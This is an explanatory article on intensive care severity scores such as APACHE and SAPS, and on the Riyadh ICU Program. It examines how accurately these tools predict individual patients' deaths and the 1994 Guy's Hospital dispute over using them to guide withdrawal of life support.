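# What decades of intensive care severity scores show about deferring life-or-death judgments to algorithms

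## What intensive care severity scores measure and what they were built for

An intensive care severity score is a number that rises with a patient's risk of dying in hospital. Staff compute it from age, chronic illness, and routine measurements such as blood pressure and blood chemistry. A formula can convert the score into a probability of death. The best-known scores date from the 1980s, and hospitals have used them ever since to compare results between intensive care units. For almost as long, doctors have argued over whether the scores should also influence their decisions about whom to admit and when to stop life support.

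An intensive care unit (ICU) treats a hospital's sickest patients in ways that ordinary wards cannot, such as mechanical ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient. Suter, Armaganidis and colleagues wrote in 1994 for a European consensus conference that doctors could now keep patients alive for weeks or months even when the outlook was dismal. They added that when a team loses hope of recovery, it takes on another duty, to help the patient die in peace.

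A large share of deaths in intensive care therefore follow a decision to limit treatment. Teres (1993), in *Trends from the United States with end of life decisions*, describes how this usually happens. The team agrees on its rounds that the prognosis is poor, talks to the family, and recommends a do-not-resuscitate order, often together with withdrawal of the ventilator. In one study of two American units, 45% of the patients who died had such an order. In another study, of all 70 deaths in a hospital over two months, doctors had withheld some treatment in 74%. All of these conversations involve someone's forecast that the patient will die, whether or not anyone has computed a score.

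### APACHE and its rivals

William Knaus, who led the development of APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), traced the idea to his first day in charge of an intensive care unit, in 1978, when a patient in septic shock died despite the staff's efforts. He recalled that the staff had plenty of information about the patient but could not organise it in time. Johnson (2014), in *Mortality prediction and acuity assessment in critical care*, retells the episode and adds that doctors then had no system for comparing a patient with similar patients they had treated before.

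The developers first intended the scores for comparing groups of patients. Wagner and Draper wrote in *Acute physiology and chronic health evaluation (APACHE II) and Medicare reimbursement* (1984) that the team set out to describe groups of intensive care patients and evaluate their care. Experienced clinicians chose 34 measurements and decided how many points to give each abnormal value. In an early comparison, patients in a community hospital's unit had much the same diagnoses as those at George Washington University's hospital, but they averaged 7 physiology points against 16 because most of them were there for observation. Comparing raw death rates would therefore have made the community hospital's care look better than it was.

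Knaus and three colleagues cut the 34 measurements to 12 in *APACHE II* (1985), which drew on 5,815 admissions to 13 American hospitals. APACHE III followed in 1991, using data on 17,440 patients from 40 hospitals, and APACHE IV in 2006, using more than 110,000 admissions to 45 hospitals. Soares and Dongelmans (2017) report in *Why should we not use APACHE II for performance measurement and benchmarking?* that clinical studies still used the 1985 version most. Knaus credits its simplicity, as it fitted on one side of a sheet of paper. APACHE III was a commercial product whose developers kept part of the formula private, and many intensive care doctors objected.

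Some of them turned to two other families of scores. The Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS) needs less data, and its third version was developed with data from patients in 307 units in 35 countries. The Mortality Probability Model (MPM) took its weights from statistical analysis of patient records, whereas APACHE had started from expert opinion. All three serve the same broad purposes, but SAPS and one form of MPM use data from about the first hour in the unit, while APACHE uses the first 24 hours. *What every intensivist should know about prognostic scoring systems and risk-adjusted mortality* ranks APACHE as the most complicated and most accurate of the three, and MPM as the least. SOFA, a daily score of organ failure, came later and matters mainly for triage.

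To audit a unit, staff add up the predicted risks of all its patients to get an expected number of deaths, then divide the actual deaths by that number. Lockrem, Lopez and colleagues (1991), in *Severity of illness*, did this for 613 patients in a surgical unit at the Cleveland Clinic. APACHE II predicted 140 deaths and 96 patients died, a ratio of 0.68. Researchers also use the scores to check that the two arms of a clinical trial contain equally sick patients.

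Some of the developers wanted the scores used at the bedside as well as for audit, so doctors who used them there were not simply misusing an audit tool. Wagner and Draper already thought that the measurements could sharpen doctors' discussions about resources "for specific patients". Teres, who helped to build MPM, reported in 1993 that the developers of APACHE III were proposing their system as a guide to when to withdraw life support, and he advised scepticism.

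### From measurements to a risk of death

To compute an APACHE II score, staff take the worst value of each of 12 measurements in the first 24 hours. Most add from 0 points (normal) to 4 (severely abnormal). Points for creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, double in acute kidney failure, and the coma scale can add up to 12. Age adds up to 6 points and severe chronic illness up to 5. The maximum score is 71.

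A hypothetical 68-year-old with pneumonia gets 3 points for a temperature of 39.2 °C, 3 for a heart rate of 145, 2 for a mean blood pressure of 60 and 3 for taking 38 breaths a minute. Low blood oxygen adds 3, acidic blood 3, a high white cell count 2 and slight confusion 1. Age adds 5 to those 20 points, for a total of 25.

The score is not yet a probability. For that, staff need the logistic equation of 1985, which ClinCalc's *APACHE II Calculator* and Medical Algorithms' *Computing the predicted death rate for acutely ill patients with APACHE II* give with identical coefficients. If R is the risk of death in hospital, then

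ln(R / (1 − R)) = −3.517 + 0.146 × score + 0.603 (only after emergency surgery) + diagnostic weight

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of death. Pneumonia falls under respiratory infection, which has a diagnostic weight of 0, and this patient has had no surgery. The right-hand side is therefore −3.517 + 3.650 = 0.133. The odds are e^0.133, or 1.14 to 1, and R is 1.14 / 2.14, about 53%. For a score of 35, the sum is 1.593, the odds are 4.92 to 1 and the risk is 83%. MSD Manuals' *APACHE II Scoring System and Mortality Estimates* gives similar rounded figures for non-surgical patients, 55% for scores of 25 to 29 and 85% for scores of 35 or more.

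The predicted risk of death depends heavily on the diagnosis, so an APACHE score of 25 is not a prognosis by itself. With that score, the risk is 12% for a patient whose breathing has failed because of asthma (weight −2.108) and 74% for one whose breathing has failed because of a tumour (weight 0.891).

Collecting the data also requires judgment. A deeply sedated patient who responds to nothing would get all 12 coma points, which multiplies the predicted odds of death almost sixfold, even though a drug caused the unresponsiveness. The Cleveland staff instead estimated how each patient would have responded without sedation. This was sensible, but another hospital that scored sedated patients as they appeared would have calculated much higher risks for identical patients.

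### What accuracy means

Accuracy has several meanings here, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. The table shows ten invented patients. Staff treat any risk above 50% as a prediction of death.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | death | died |
| B | 80% | death | survived |
| C | 70% | death | died |
| D | 45% | survival | died |
| E | 35% | survival | survived |
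| F | 30% | survival | died |
| G | 20% | survival | survived |
| H, I, J | 10% each | survival | all survived |

Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who die above patients who survive. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). Pollack's *Prognostication Scores* explains the AUC by pairing a patient who died with one who survived: it is the proportion of such pairs in which the patient who died had the higher score. The table contains 4 × 6 = 24 pairs, and the model ranks 20 of them correctly, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

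Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the observed death rate. The ten risks in the table add up to 4.0 and four patients died, so the model's total is correct. A proper check needs many more patients and compares predicted and actual deaths within each band of risk. Halving every risk in the table would leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but the model would then predict two deaths where four occurred.

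Sensitivity and specificity depend on the cut-off. Sensitivity is the share of deaths that the model predicted, here two of four, or 50%. Specificity is the share of survivors whose survival it predicted, five of six, or 83%. The positive predictive value is the share of predicted deaths that happened, two of three, or 67%. The negative predictive value is the share of predicted survivals that happened, five of seven, or 71%. The model wrongly predicted that Patient B would die. Patient B makes up 17% of all survivors but 33% of all predicted deaths, and the second percentage is the one that matters to a family told that their relative will die.

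### Why a 90% risk does not pick out a patient

The Cleveland audit included 14 patients with a predicted risk of death between 90% and 99%. The model predicted 13.1 deaths among them, and 12 died, which is a good result for an audit. At the bedside, it means that two patients who were predicted to be almost certain to die left the hospital alive, and their predicted risk did not distinguish them beforehand from those who died.

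*Prognosis and Clinical Predictive Models for Critically Ill Patients* (Thibault, 1997) illustrates how a model can predict a group's death rate accurately without identifying which patients will die. If a model predicts 50% mortality for 100 patients and 50 die, it is exactly right about the group. Yet a doctor who used it to name the 50 who would die could in theory be wrong about every one of them. That result is unlikely, since names drawn at random would be right about half the time.

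Thibault also argued that the models are least trustworthy for the patients at highest risk, where doctors would most want to rely on them. Few patients have a risk of death above 90%, so the estimates there are imprecise. In the Cleveland data, for example, 12 of the 14 high-risk patients died, so the true death rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 57% and 98%. A Mayo Clinic team found a much larger error in a group of extremely ill patients, for whom APACHE III's predictions were more than five times too pessimistic, according to HospiMedica's *Making Care Decisions for ICU Patients* (2005).

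Databases have grown enormously since Thibault wrote, and larger samples reduce this kind of uncertainty. They can establish that a group's risk of death is 90% and not 75%, but they cannot by themselves identify which ten in a hundred patients will live. A model needs information that separates those ten from the rest, and a first-day score leaves out much of what happens later, including the response to treatment. Teres gives an example from the study of two American units. When doctors there recommended stopping the ventilator, the patients' APACHE scores were not especially high. The doctors had based their decisions on such things as metastatic cancer or weeks of infection, and treatment had meanwhile brought many of the measurements back towards normal.

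Hospital death is also a narrow outcome. A patient may care more about being able to think clearly after leaving, or about living at home again, and the standard scores don't estimate the chance of either.

### Why the scores go out of date

A severity score is based on how past patients fared under the treatment of their time. As care improves, patients with the same measurements survive more often, and the old equation predicts too many deaths. Statisticians call this calibration drift. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* gives an example from heart surgery, where the EuroSCORE model was applied to 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% over that time, while the model's average predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6%.

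Intensive care severity scores can overestimate deaths. *External Validation of the Simplified Acute Physiology Score-3* (López-Marquez, Álvarez-Maldonado and Cerón-Díaz, 2026) covers 5,033 patients in Mexico between 2009 and 2024. SAPS 3 predicted that 31% would die, and 24% did. APACHE IV overestimated deaths in Hong Kong from 2008 to 2018, according to *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*. Knaus, who developed APACHE, warns users of MDCalc's *APACHE II Score* calculator that scoring systems do not improve with age, and he tells them to use the score alongside outcomes from current patients.

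Drift is mostly a nuisance in an audit. A ratio of 0.68 like Cleveland's might reflect excellent care, an unusual mix of patients or an ageing equation, and the ratio alone is not enough to tell which. Drift is more serious at the bedside because an old score tends to overestimate a patient's risk of death. The recorded deaths are not a neutral standard either, since some of them followed a doctor's own prediction that the patient would die.

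### What the profession advised

The European consensus conference met in Paris in December 1993, and its invited experts included Knaus, Teres and other developers of the scores. Its jury concluded that severity scores had little or no role in decisions about an individual patient, citing their low sensitivity and their reliance on data from the first 24 hours. The jury did endorse the scores for clinical trials and for predicting mortality in groups.

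Thibault's essay appeared three years later as an appendix to a report on care at the end of life by the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body. It gives his own view, not the committee's. He was less dismissive of predictions than the jury. A prediction, he wrote, is "one more piece of information, like any other diagnostic test", and doctors should read it alongside the full clinical picture and the wishes of patient and family. When to stop treatment would remain an individual decision.

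More recent advice is at least as restrictive. *How to use intensive care unit scoring systems* (Moralez, Amado and colleagues, 2025) tells intensive care doctors that the scores predict mortality in populations and not in individuals, that they are not an adequate guide to the goals of a patient's care, and that they are not tools for triage. The guide is by five specialists in Rio de Janeiro, not a professional society. But a society's endorsement of a score can be just as narrow. In 2009 the Brazilian Association of Intensive Care recommended SAPS 3 for evaluating and comparing units, according to *External validation of SAPS 3 and MPM0-III scores in 48,816 patients*.

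There was dissent from the start. *The ethical appropriateness of using prognostic scoring systems in clinical management* (1994) conceded that all the scores had limitations, but replied that clinical judgment does too and that doctors had relied on it for years. It argued that if acting on a doctor's estimate is ethical, acting on a score is equally so.

This is a good answer to the complaint about groups and individuals. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 90% chance of dying also can't tell whether that patient is among the 10% who will live. Doctors also disagree with each other. Pollack describes a survey in which paediatric cancer and intensive care specialists read the same cases, and some chose full aggressive treatment where others chose comfort care only. The argument is a weaker answer to the complaint about missing information. By the tenth day a doctor knows how the patient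 has responded to treatment, which a score from the first day does not include. Even if doctors and scores were equally fallible, that would justify consulting both, which is close to what Thibault recommended, but not letting the score decide.

### How accurate the newest models are

Machine learning has improved the ranking of patients. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Models Versus Conventional Scoring Systems* (Pradhan, Shekhar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies with about 500,000 admissions. The newer models had AUCs between 0.83 and 0.97, 0.04 to 0.19 higher than those of the conventional scores. The studies reported calibration too unevenly for the reviewers to combine the results, so the gain is well documented only for discrimination.

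Models perform somewhat worse when they move to a new hospital. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.88 to 0.90 in the database used to train the model, but 0.81 in a separate collection of 54,696 stays, where a standard machine-learning method did slightly better. *Augmenting Mortality Prediction in Critically Ill Adults With Medication Data* (October 2025) found that machine learning did about as well as ordinary regression in a later group of patients. The model that held up best in that group had an AUC of 0.78 and poor calibration. APACHE II had an AUC of 0.863 in 1985, but its developers tested it on the same patients they had used to derive it.

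Pradhan and colleagues reported a pooled sensitivity of 84.5% and a pooled specificity of 79.1%. Among 1,000 patients with the 11.9% death rate of the 54,696-stay collection, a model with those pooled figures would correctly predict about 101 of the 119 deaths. It would also predict death for about 184 of the 881 survivors, which is 21% of all survivors and 65% of all predicted deaths. The researchers who chose these cut-offs were comparing models, not deciding when to turn off a ventilator. A stricter cut-off would reduce the false predictions of death but miss more of the deaths.

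## The Riyadh program, which named the patients who would die

An APACHE score gives a probability of death, and even a very high probability doesn't settle whether a particular patient will die. Rene Chang, Sydney Jacobs and Berni Lee of the Riyadh Armed Forces Hospital in Saudi Arabia wanted a yes-or-no prediction for each patient. In the second half of the 1980s they wrote a computer program that tracked patients' daily scores and picked out individuals it predicted would die in hospital. It was sold as the Riyadh ICU Program, or RIP. Turner, in the Cape Town thesis *Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care with Special Reference to Cardiac Surgery*, calls the name unfortunate and notes that it was soon to change.

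Turner points out that somebody has to choose a cut-off to turn a probability into a prediction. Much of what follows is about how the Riyadh team chose theirs.

### Deciding whom to feed through a vein

The project began with nutrition. The Riyadh unit fed most patients through the gut and reserved total parenteral nutrition (feeding through a vein) for those who could not tolerate this (Chang, Jacobs and Lee, 1987, *Gastrointestinal dysfunction among intensive care unit patients*). In 1986 the same three proposed in *The Lancet* that APACHE II could identify patients who would not benefit from intravenous feeding, which would make a forecast of death a reason to withhold a treatment. In *Predicting outcome among intensive care unit patients using computerised trend analysis*, Chang, Jacobs and Lee (1988) described this as the first use of APACHE II to predict individual patients' outcomes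 as an aid to clinical decisions.

The 1986 method used two APACHE II assessments per patient. It produced no false predictions of death, but its inventors thought it still left too much to chance. Turner quotes an editorial in *The Lancet* on the proposal, which advised doctors to use statistics "as the drunken man uses the lamppost - for support rather than illumination".

Taaffe, Herrmann and Hopefl (1989) independently tested the feeding idea in *Failure of APACHE II alone as a predictor of mortality*, which followed 61 patients on intravenous feeding, 47% of whom died in hospital. With a cut-off at a 60% risk of death, the score had a sensitivity of 27.6% and a specificity of 96.9%. This corresponds to correctly predicting 8 of 29 deaths and wrongly predicting death for one of 32 survivors, so one in nine predictions of death was false. They concluded that a score from admission, or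 from the day when doctors were considering the feeding, was not useful for finding patients who would not benefit. By then the Riyadh team had moved on to a more elaborate method.

### The 1988 algorithm

Chang and colleagues listed several objections to using the standard APACHE II calculation to predict an individual patient's death. The calculation covers only the first day, but patients' conditions change and other organs often fail later. The risk equation also requires staff to pick a single main diagnosis. This is hardest for patients with several failing organs, for whom doctors would most want a prediction. The team added that clinicians, patients and relatives would never accept a major decision based on one assessment.

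The program therefore used a fresh APACHE II score every day and raised it if organs were failing. The team took its definitions of failure from Knaus, with an added test for the liver. A heart rate of 54 or below counted as cardiovascular failure, for instance, as did a mean blood pressure of 49 or below. The correction was

organ failure score = APACHE II score × (1 + organ failure coefficient)

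The coefficients came from death rates Knaus had found in more than 5,500 patients. Among patients on their first day of organ failure, 22% of those with one failing organ went on to die, as did 52% of those with two and 80% of those with three or more. The Riyadh team divided these percentages by 1,000 to get coefficients of 0.022, 0.052 and 0.080, but did not explain why they chose 1,000. Dividing by such a large number kept the correction small, and even a week of failure in three organs raised the score by only 10%.

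To find the rules, the team plotted the daily scores of 100 consecutive patients and looked for patterns that distinguished those who died from those who survived. They found and named four. To set the cut-off for the first day's score, they also drew on earlier experience with more than 300 patients.

| Pattern | When the program predicts death |
|---|---|
| High scorer | The first day's score is above 35 |
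| Fuzzy band | The first day's score is above 31 but no higher than 35, and by the second day it has not fallen by more than 2.5 |
| Leaper | On any later day the score is above 27 and has risen by more than 2.5 since the day before |
| Creeper | The score climbs slowly, by a point or two a day, and passes 35 |

The fuzzy band gave very sick patients a day to respond to treatment. A patient whose score fell from 33 to 30 was not predicted to die, but one whose score fell only to 31 was, despite the improvement. Even a large rise did not count toward a prediction of death if it ended below 27.

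The team made an exception for patients in diabetic ketoacidosis, disregarding their first two days because these patients arrive with alarming measurements and recover quickly. After an operation or a serious complication of treatment, the program also treated the raised score as a first-day score and made no prediction until the next day.

For example, a patient might have an APACHE II score of 24 and one failing organ. The organ failure score is 24 × 1.022, or 24.5, and the program makes no prediction. The next day the APACHE II score is 26 and a second organ has failed. If this counts as the first day of two-organ failure, the organ failure score is 26 × 1.052, or 27.4. That is above 27 and 2.8 higher than the day before, so the patient is a leaper and the program predicts death. If the APACHE II score had risen only to 25, the organ failure score would have been 26.3 and the program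 would have made no prediction.

Breathing 25 times a minute instead of 24 can add one APACHE II point. The patient in the example is also far from the extremes of the scale. On the first day in intensive care, the standard equation would convert a score of 26 into a risk of death of about 57% for someone with pneumonia who has had no surgery. The program's prediction that this patient would die was based almost entirely on how fast the score changed and in which direction.

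### The first test and the 1.4% error rate

The team drew up the rules so that none of the survivors among the first 100 patients met them, and the rules identified 16 of the 35 who died. The real test was on the next 210 patients, 72 of whom died. Staff continued to treat all 210 and did not use the program's output to decide whether to withdraw treatment.

The program predicted 37 of the 72 deaths and made no false predictions. Ten of the 37 were high scorers, 4 came from the fuzzy band, 22 were leapers and one was a creeper. A single first-day APACHE II score above 35 would have predicted 7 deaths, and daily APACHE II scores without the organ failure correction would have predicted 26. Most of the improvement therefore came from watching patients over time. The gain from 26 to 37 was not statistically significant.

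The program could only predict death, and it made no prediction for the other 173 patients. Of these, 35 (one in five) died. The paper's results tables list all 173 as "predicted to live", although its methods section more accurately calls their outcome unpredictable.

Chang and colleagues knew that the program could still make errors, even though it had made none in 210 patients. They estimated the long-term risk with the rule of three, which applies when something has not happened in n attempts. If its true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. This is an upper limit, because a higher true rate would probably have produced at least one case. For 210 patients the limit is 3/210, or 1.43%, and the paper presented this as the estimated risk of a false prediction.

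The arithmetic is right, but 210 is the wrong number to divide by, because only the program's 37 predictions of death could have been false predictions of death. Three divided by 37 is about 8%, so the test was compatible with the program being wrong about one in every 12 patients it predicted would die. The 1.43% limit applies to false predictions among all admissions, including patients who were never in much danger.

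The cut-off of 35 also rested on little evidence. In a companion paper, *Audit of intensive care*, Jacobs, Chang and colleagues (1988) reported that none of their 19 patients with a first-day APACHE II score above 35 had survived. By the same reasoning, 19 deaths out of 19 are compatible with a true survival rate of up to about 15%. Knaus had found that 16% of American patients with such scores survived. The Riyadh team noticed the disagreement and suggested that they might not have admitted patients with the kinds of illness that people survive at such scores, or that their way of scoring coma might have been responsible.

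Jacobs and colleagues chose to score coma generously. They used the patient's best level of consciousness in the first 24 hours, where Knaus had used the worst, and recorded heavily sedated patients as normal until they could examine them properly. The audit describes a woman with eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, who arrived deeply unconscious after a large dose of diazepam, was scored as fully alert, and died. They accepted errors of this kind because the coma scale carries so much weight in APACHE II that overstating a patient's coma could produce a false prediction of death.

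These cautious cut-offs also depended on one hospital's practices. The Riyadh unit had six beds and took patients by air from all over the country, some of them injured more than a week earlier. Chang and colleagues warned that other units might need higher cut-offs and recommended at least a year of local validation before anyone relied on the program.

*Outcome prediction for the individual patient in the ICU* (Chang and Bihari, 1994) reported a validation in 831 patients whose doctors did not see the predictions. The program predicted 109 of 290 deaths, again with no false predictions of death, and made three-quarters of its predictions within a week. With 109 predictions, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% for the rate of false predictions. But the rule assumes that future patients and their treatment will be like those already counted.

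### Doctors and nurses against the program

The Riyadh team also measured how often clinicians were wrong. In *Accuracy of decisions to withdraw therapy in critically ill patients* (Chang, Lee and Jacobs, 1989), two doctors and the unit's senior nurses assessed every patient daily and classed each as "will die" or outcome unknown. Nobody acted on these judgments or on the program's predictions. The clinicians' false-positive rates were between 7.7% and 16.7%, and the program again made no false predictions. Chang and Bihari later gave the lower end of the clinicians' range as 11%, in a study of 227 patients. They used "false-positive diagnosis rate" to mean the share of predicted deaths that did not happen. If the 1989 figures mean the same thing, between one in 13 and one in 6 of the patients a clinician expected to die left the hospital alive.

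That is a serious error rate for a judgment that often leads to withdrawal of life support, and the comparison fairly challenged anyone who thought the existing practice was safe. But it does not show that the program was the better judge overall. A forecaster can avoid false predictions by making very few, and the Riyadh rules came from a search for cut-offs that no survivor had crossed, while the clinicians had no such instruction. A fair test would compare how many deaths each side predicted at the same rate of error.

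The clinicians and the program also predicted death for partly different patients. Every patient whom both a clinician and the program expected to die did die, but these patients accounted for only 20% of all deaths.

### Wales and Glasgow

Jacobs, Arnold and colleagues (1992) reported the first large test outside Riyadh in *The Riyadh Intensive Care Program applied to a mortality analysis*. They ran the program on the records of 1,155 patients from a teaching hospital, which Turner places in Wales. The first author shares a surname and initial with one of the program's inventors, so the test may not have been fully independent. The program predicted 14.8% of the 209 deaths, or about 31, compared with 51% in Riyadh. It also predicted death for three patients who survived. Specificity was 99.8%, but nearly 9% of the program's roughly 34 predictions of death were wrong.

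The hospital's consultants had judged the outcome hopeless in 115 of the 209 patients who died. The program made no prediction in at least 84 of those cases, so a doctor who waited for it to agree would usually never have got that agreement. Comparing the consultants with the program would require knowing how often the consultants gave up on a patient who then recovered, and these figures cover only patients who died.

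All three false predictions came late in the 17-month study. Jacobs and colleagues suspected that a change in the hospital's antibiotic policy was the cause. If they were right, patients whose scores matched the pattern of a fatal decline were now recovering, and the program's rules had begun to go out of date in under a year and a half. They said they would be unhappy to recommend general use of such a program without a careful explanation of its significance and dangers.

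The worst result came from Glasgow, where Hope and Plenderleith tested the program on 617 patients for *The Riyadh Intensive Care Program mortality prediction algorithm* (1995). It predicted that 119 would die, but 24 of them (20.2%) recovered well enough to go home. Chang and Bihari put the figure at about 4% at Guy's Hospital in London.

| Test | Patients | Predicted deaths | False predictions | As a share of all survivors | As a share of predicted deaths |
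|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riyadh | 210 | 37 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Wales | 1,155 | about 34 | 3 | under 0.5% | about 9% |
| Glasgow | 617 | 119 | 24 | 5.2% | 20.2% |

Even in Glasgow the specificity was about 95%, because it is measured against all survivors, of whom there were roughly 460. Most of them had probably never come near the cut-offs, yet each of these counts as a success for the program. If the hospital had also admitted another 460 people for overnight observation and all of them had gone home, specificity would have risen above 97%, but 24 of the 119 patients whose deaths the program had predicted would still have survived. Dividing by all 210 patients made the Riyadh error rate look small for the same reason.

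Most of the Glasgow errors came from the rules about trends. The rule for the first day's score did about as well as an ordinary APACHE II score on admission. The trend rules were the program's main invention and had supplied most of its correct predictions in Riyadh, but they were based on little data. The team had set the trend cut-offs using 100 patients, and only 16 of those who died met any of the program's rules. A rise of 2.5 points to a score above 27 may also have indicated a different risk of death in Glasgow, where the patients, treatment and perhaps the scoring of coma differed. Hope and Plenderleith's results do not show how much each of these factors contributed to the errors.

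They did find that the program detected more deaths than the admission APACHE II risk when both were set to the same specificity, so the daily scores were informative. But they concluded that the program's predictions of death were wrong too often to use in decisions about patients, and that the program did not justify the considerable extra work of collecting the data.

### The case for letting a program predict death

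In their 1988 paper, Chang and colleagues answered the 1986 editorial's warning about self-fulfilling predictions. They agreed that if doctors withdraw treatment because of a computer's prediction, the patient will certainly die. But doctors were already withdrawing treatment based on their own experience, which nobody could define or measure and which differed from one doctor to the next. Chang and colleagues called those decisions "just as self-fulfilling" and argued that what mattered was which kind of prediction was more accurate.

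They responded similarly to the fear that computer predictions would lead doctors to give up on patients too easily, saying this could happen only if doctors abandoned their responsibility and followed the computer blindly. They weighed this risk against the harm of prolonging the death of someone who cannot recover, including the distress to relatives and the financial cost. They estimated that stopping treatment on the day of each prediction would have saved 249 of the 1,653 days that their 310 patients spent in intensive care.

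They were right about self-fulfilment. If doctors withdraw treatment and the patient dies, the record can't show that the forecast was mistaken, whether it came from a doctor or a program. But this also weakens the case for using the program, because its accuracy could be checked only while nobody acted on its predictions. If the Glasgow doctors had withdrawn life support from everyone the program predicted would die, then by Chang and colleagues' own reasoning the 24 who went home would have died too, and the hospital's records would have shown 119 correct predictions out of 119.

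A fixed rule has the advantage that other researchers can test it. Hope and Plenderleith applied the Riyadh team's rules to 617 new patients and rejected the rules. Nobody can test an experienced consultant's judgment in quite that way. The risk is that a badly placed cut-off repeats its mistake in every hospital that installs the software, whereas individual doctors make different mistakes and colleagues may catch some of them.

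Near the end of the paper, Chang and colleagues wrote that much of the moral dilemma in these decisions comes from clinicians' "acute awareness of their fallibility". This helps to explain the appeal of a program that had never yet been wrong. If doctors hesitate to stop a ventilator mainly because they might be mistaken, a prediction with almost no error removes most of their reason to hesitate. In Glasgow, the program would have removed a doubt that was fully justified. Even a certain prognosis would leave part of the dilemma, because it doesn't settle how much treatment the patient would have wanted before dying.

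Doctors used the program once during the 1988 study. They had judged a patient's prognosis hopeless, but used the program's results to justify continuing maximal treatment, and the patient survived.

A single survivor proves little, and the absence of a predicted death was weak evidence that a patient would recover, since one in five patients without such a prediction in the test group died. It was still a reason to question a judgment that a patient was "hopeless", and the 1989 comparison suggests that clinicians' pessimism needed questioning fairly often. A unit could have adopted a rule of withdrawing life support only when clinicians and program agreed. The program could then have delayed a withdrawal but never prompted one, and its false predictions would have done harm only where a clinician had made the same mistake. But in the 1989 comparison, clinicians and program had agreed in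 advance on only a fifth of the deaths, so under this rule most dying patients would have stayed on full treatment until they died or the doctors set the rule aside.

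## Guy's Hospital in 1994 and the dispute over who decides

When the Riyadh team tested their program, they kept its predictions out of decisions to withdraw treatment. In August 1994 David Bihari, the director of intensive care at Guy's Hospital in London, said on national television that he would use the program to help decide whose treatment to stop. His team had been testing it, and *The Lancet* published their results that autumn.

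### Six survivors out of 137

Atkinson, Bihari and colleagues (1994), in *Identification of futility in intensive care*, used a program that predicted deaths from daily changes in the Riyadh organ failure score. Of 3,600 patients, the program predicted that 137 would die, and 131 of them did. The six who survived were 4.4% of the predicted deaths and about 0.2% of all survivors. Two of the six died later, but the other four were alive with a good quality of life when the team wrote the paper. Because there were only 137 predictions of death, the true share of false ones could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 9%. The program also missed more than three-quarters of the roughly 560 deaths.

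The team counted a prediction of death as correct if the patient died within 90 days of leaving hospital, whereas the Riyadh tests had counted only deaths in hospital. By the Riyadh standard, the program may have been wrong about more than six patients, because any patient it expected to die who went home and died two months later would also count as an error.

The 137 patients spent 1,492 days in intensive care and accounted for 16.7% of its total cost. Half of them died within two days of the prediction. Others lived much longer, and 62% of the group's days in intensive care came after the program predicted death. The team put the effective cost of intensive care at £129,651 per survivor. If the days after a prediction cost as much as the days before it, stopping treatment as soon as the program predicted death would have saved about 10% of all spending on intensive care, or the cost of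 about 370 average admissions.

Atkinson and colleagues wrote that, used prospectively, the algorithm could indicate that further intensive care was futile, but "at the cost of 1 in 20 patients who would survive" if that care continued. They meant one in 20 of the patients predicted to die, not of all admissions. Even so, four people recovered with such treatment, which makes "futile" an odd word for it.

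### The broadcast

Bihari made his announcement on the BBC 1 programme *Here and Now*. He said he had to cut his £3.3 million budget by between 3% and 7%. Asked whether the computer would directly affect whether patients lived or died, he said yes, it would help his staff "identify those patients who should have their treatment stopped". He said he was trying to provide a service with the money he had, and if there was not enough he had to "act accordingly".

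The next morning, The Independent's *'Death by computer' proposition dismissed* described an American "Domesday" computer that flashed up a coffin symbol for any patient unlikely to survive 90 days. A spokesman for the hospital's trust, Guy's and St Thomas's, told the paper that the computer was for audit only and that Bihari had no authority to use it in clinical decisions. Bihari had also not asked the trust's ethics committee for clearance. Fellow consultants accused him of scaremongering to make a political point before he moved to Australia, and one called him a well-known self-publicist.

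Two outside specialists played the story down. Gilbert Park, who ran intensive care at Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge, said his unit had had such a computer for five years and the program's developers had meant it only for audit. He was wrong about its purpose, since the Riyadh team had designed it to predict individual patients' deaths. Kathy Rowan, the director of audit and research at the Intensive Care Society, said she knew of no published research behind Bihari's claim of 95% to 96% accuracy. *The Lancet* had not yet published the Guy's study.

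### What the letters argued

Richard Nicholson, the editor of the *Bulletin of Medical Ethics*, defended the program in The Independent: "The computer doesn't switch off the ventilator, the doctor does." He thought the program was no different from the methods doctors had used for years to predict survival. Bihari made a similar argument a few days later in a letter to the paper, *Computers do not decide to stop life support*. He wrote that doctors and families make these decisions, and that they need objective information from many sources, including examinations, X-rays and blood tests. A program that could identify patients with a 95% risk of death would be another source.

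Nicholson and Bihari were right about who would act, but a doctor can keep formal control and still defer completely to the program. If a unit stopped treatment every time the coffin appeared, doctors would still turn off the ventilators, but the program's cut-offs would determine which ones. Whether the doctor or the program decides depends on how often the doctor overrides it and why, which neither man discussed.

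In his letter, Bihari defended the program as a source of information and argued that ignoring it would be unethical. He wrote that patients who die in intensive care suffer greatly, and that this suffering is worthwhile only when they have a reasonable chance of recovery. He also pointed to the shortage of beds. Units were refusing perhaps one in four of the patients referred to them, and hospitals were cancelling major surgery. He called this "rationing on a grand scale", although he doubted that no more money was available. He added that the trust had not told him to shut the program down.

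Other doctors complained of the shortage of intensive care beds in London. Mitchell, Grounds and Bennett, writing from a 12-bed unit in a London teaching hospital, said in *Intensive care in the ailing UK health care system* that the shortage worried them and that planned hospital mergers would probably make it worse.

J. H. Coakley, another intensive care consultant, wrote *Human side to death computer* (1994) on the day the story appeared, and agreed with more of Bihari's case than the headlines would suggest. Intensive care mostly supports the organs until they recover on their own, so it offers nothing to a patient whose underlying disease is fatal. Doctors often cannot identify these patients at admission, so they sometimes have to withdraw treatment later. Coakley thought that knowing how similar patients with similar scores had fared would probably help. But in Coakley's view, letting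 a computer determine the outcome would be a considerable departure from accepted practice, and a computer could not replace years of experience with very ill patients.

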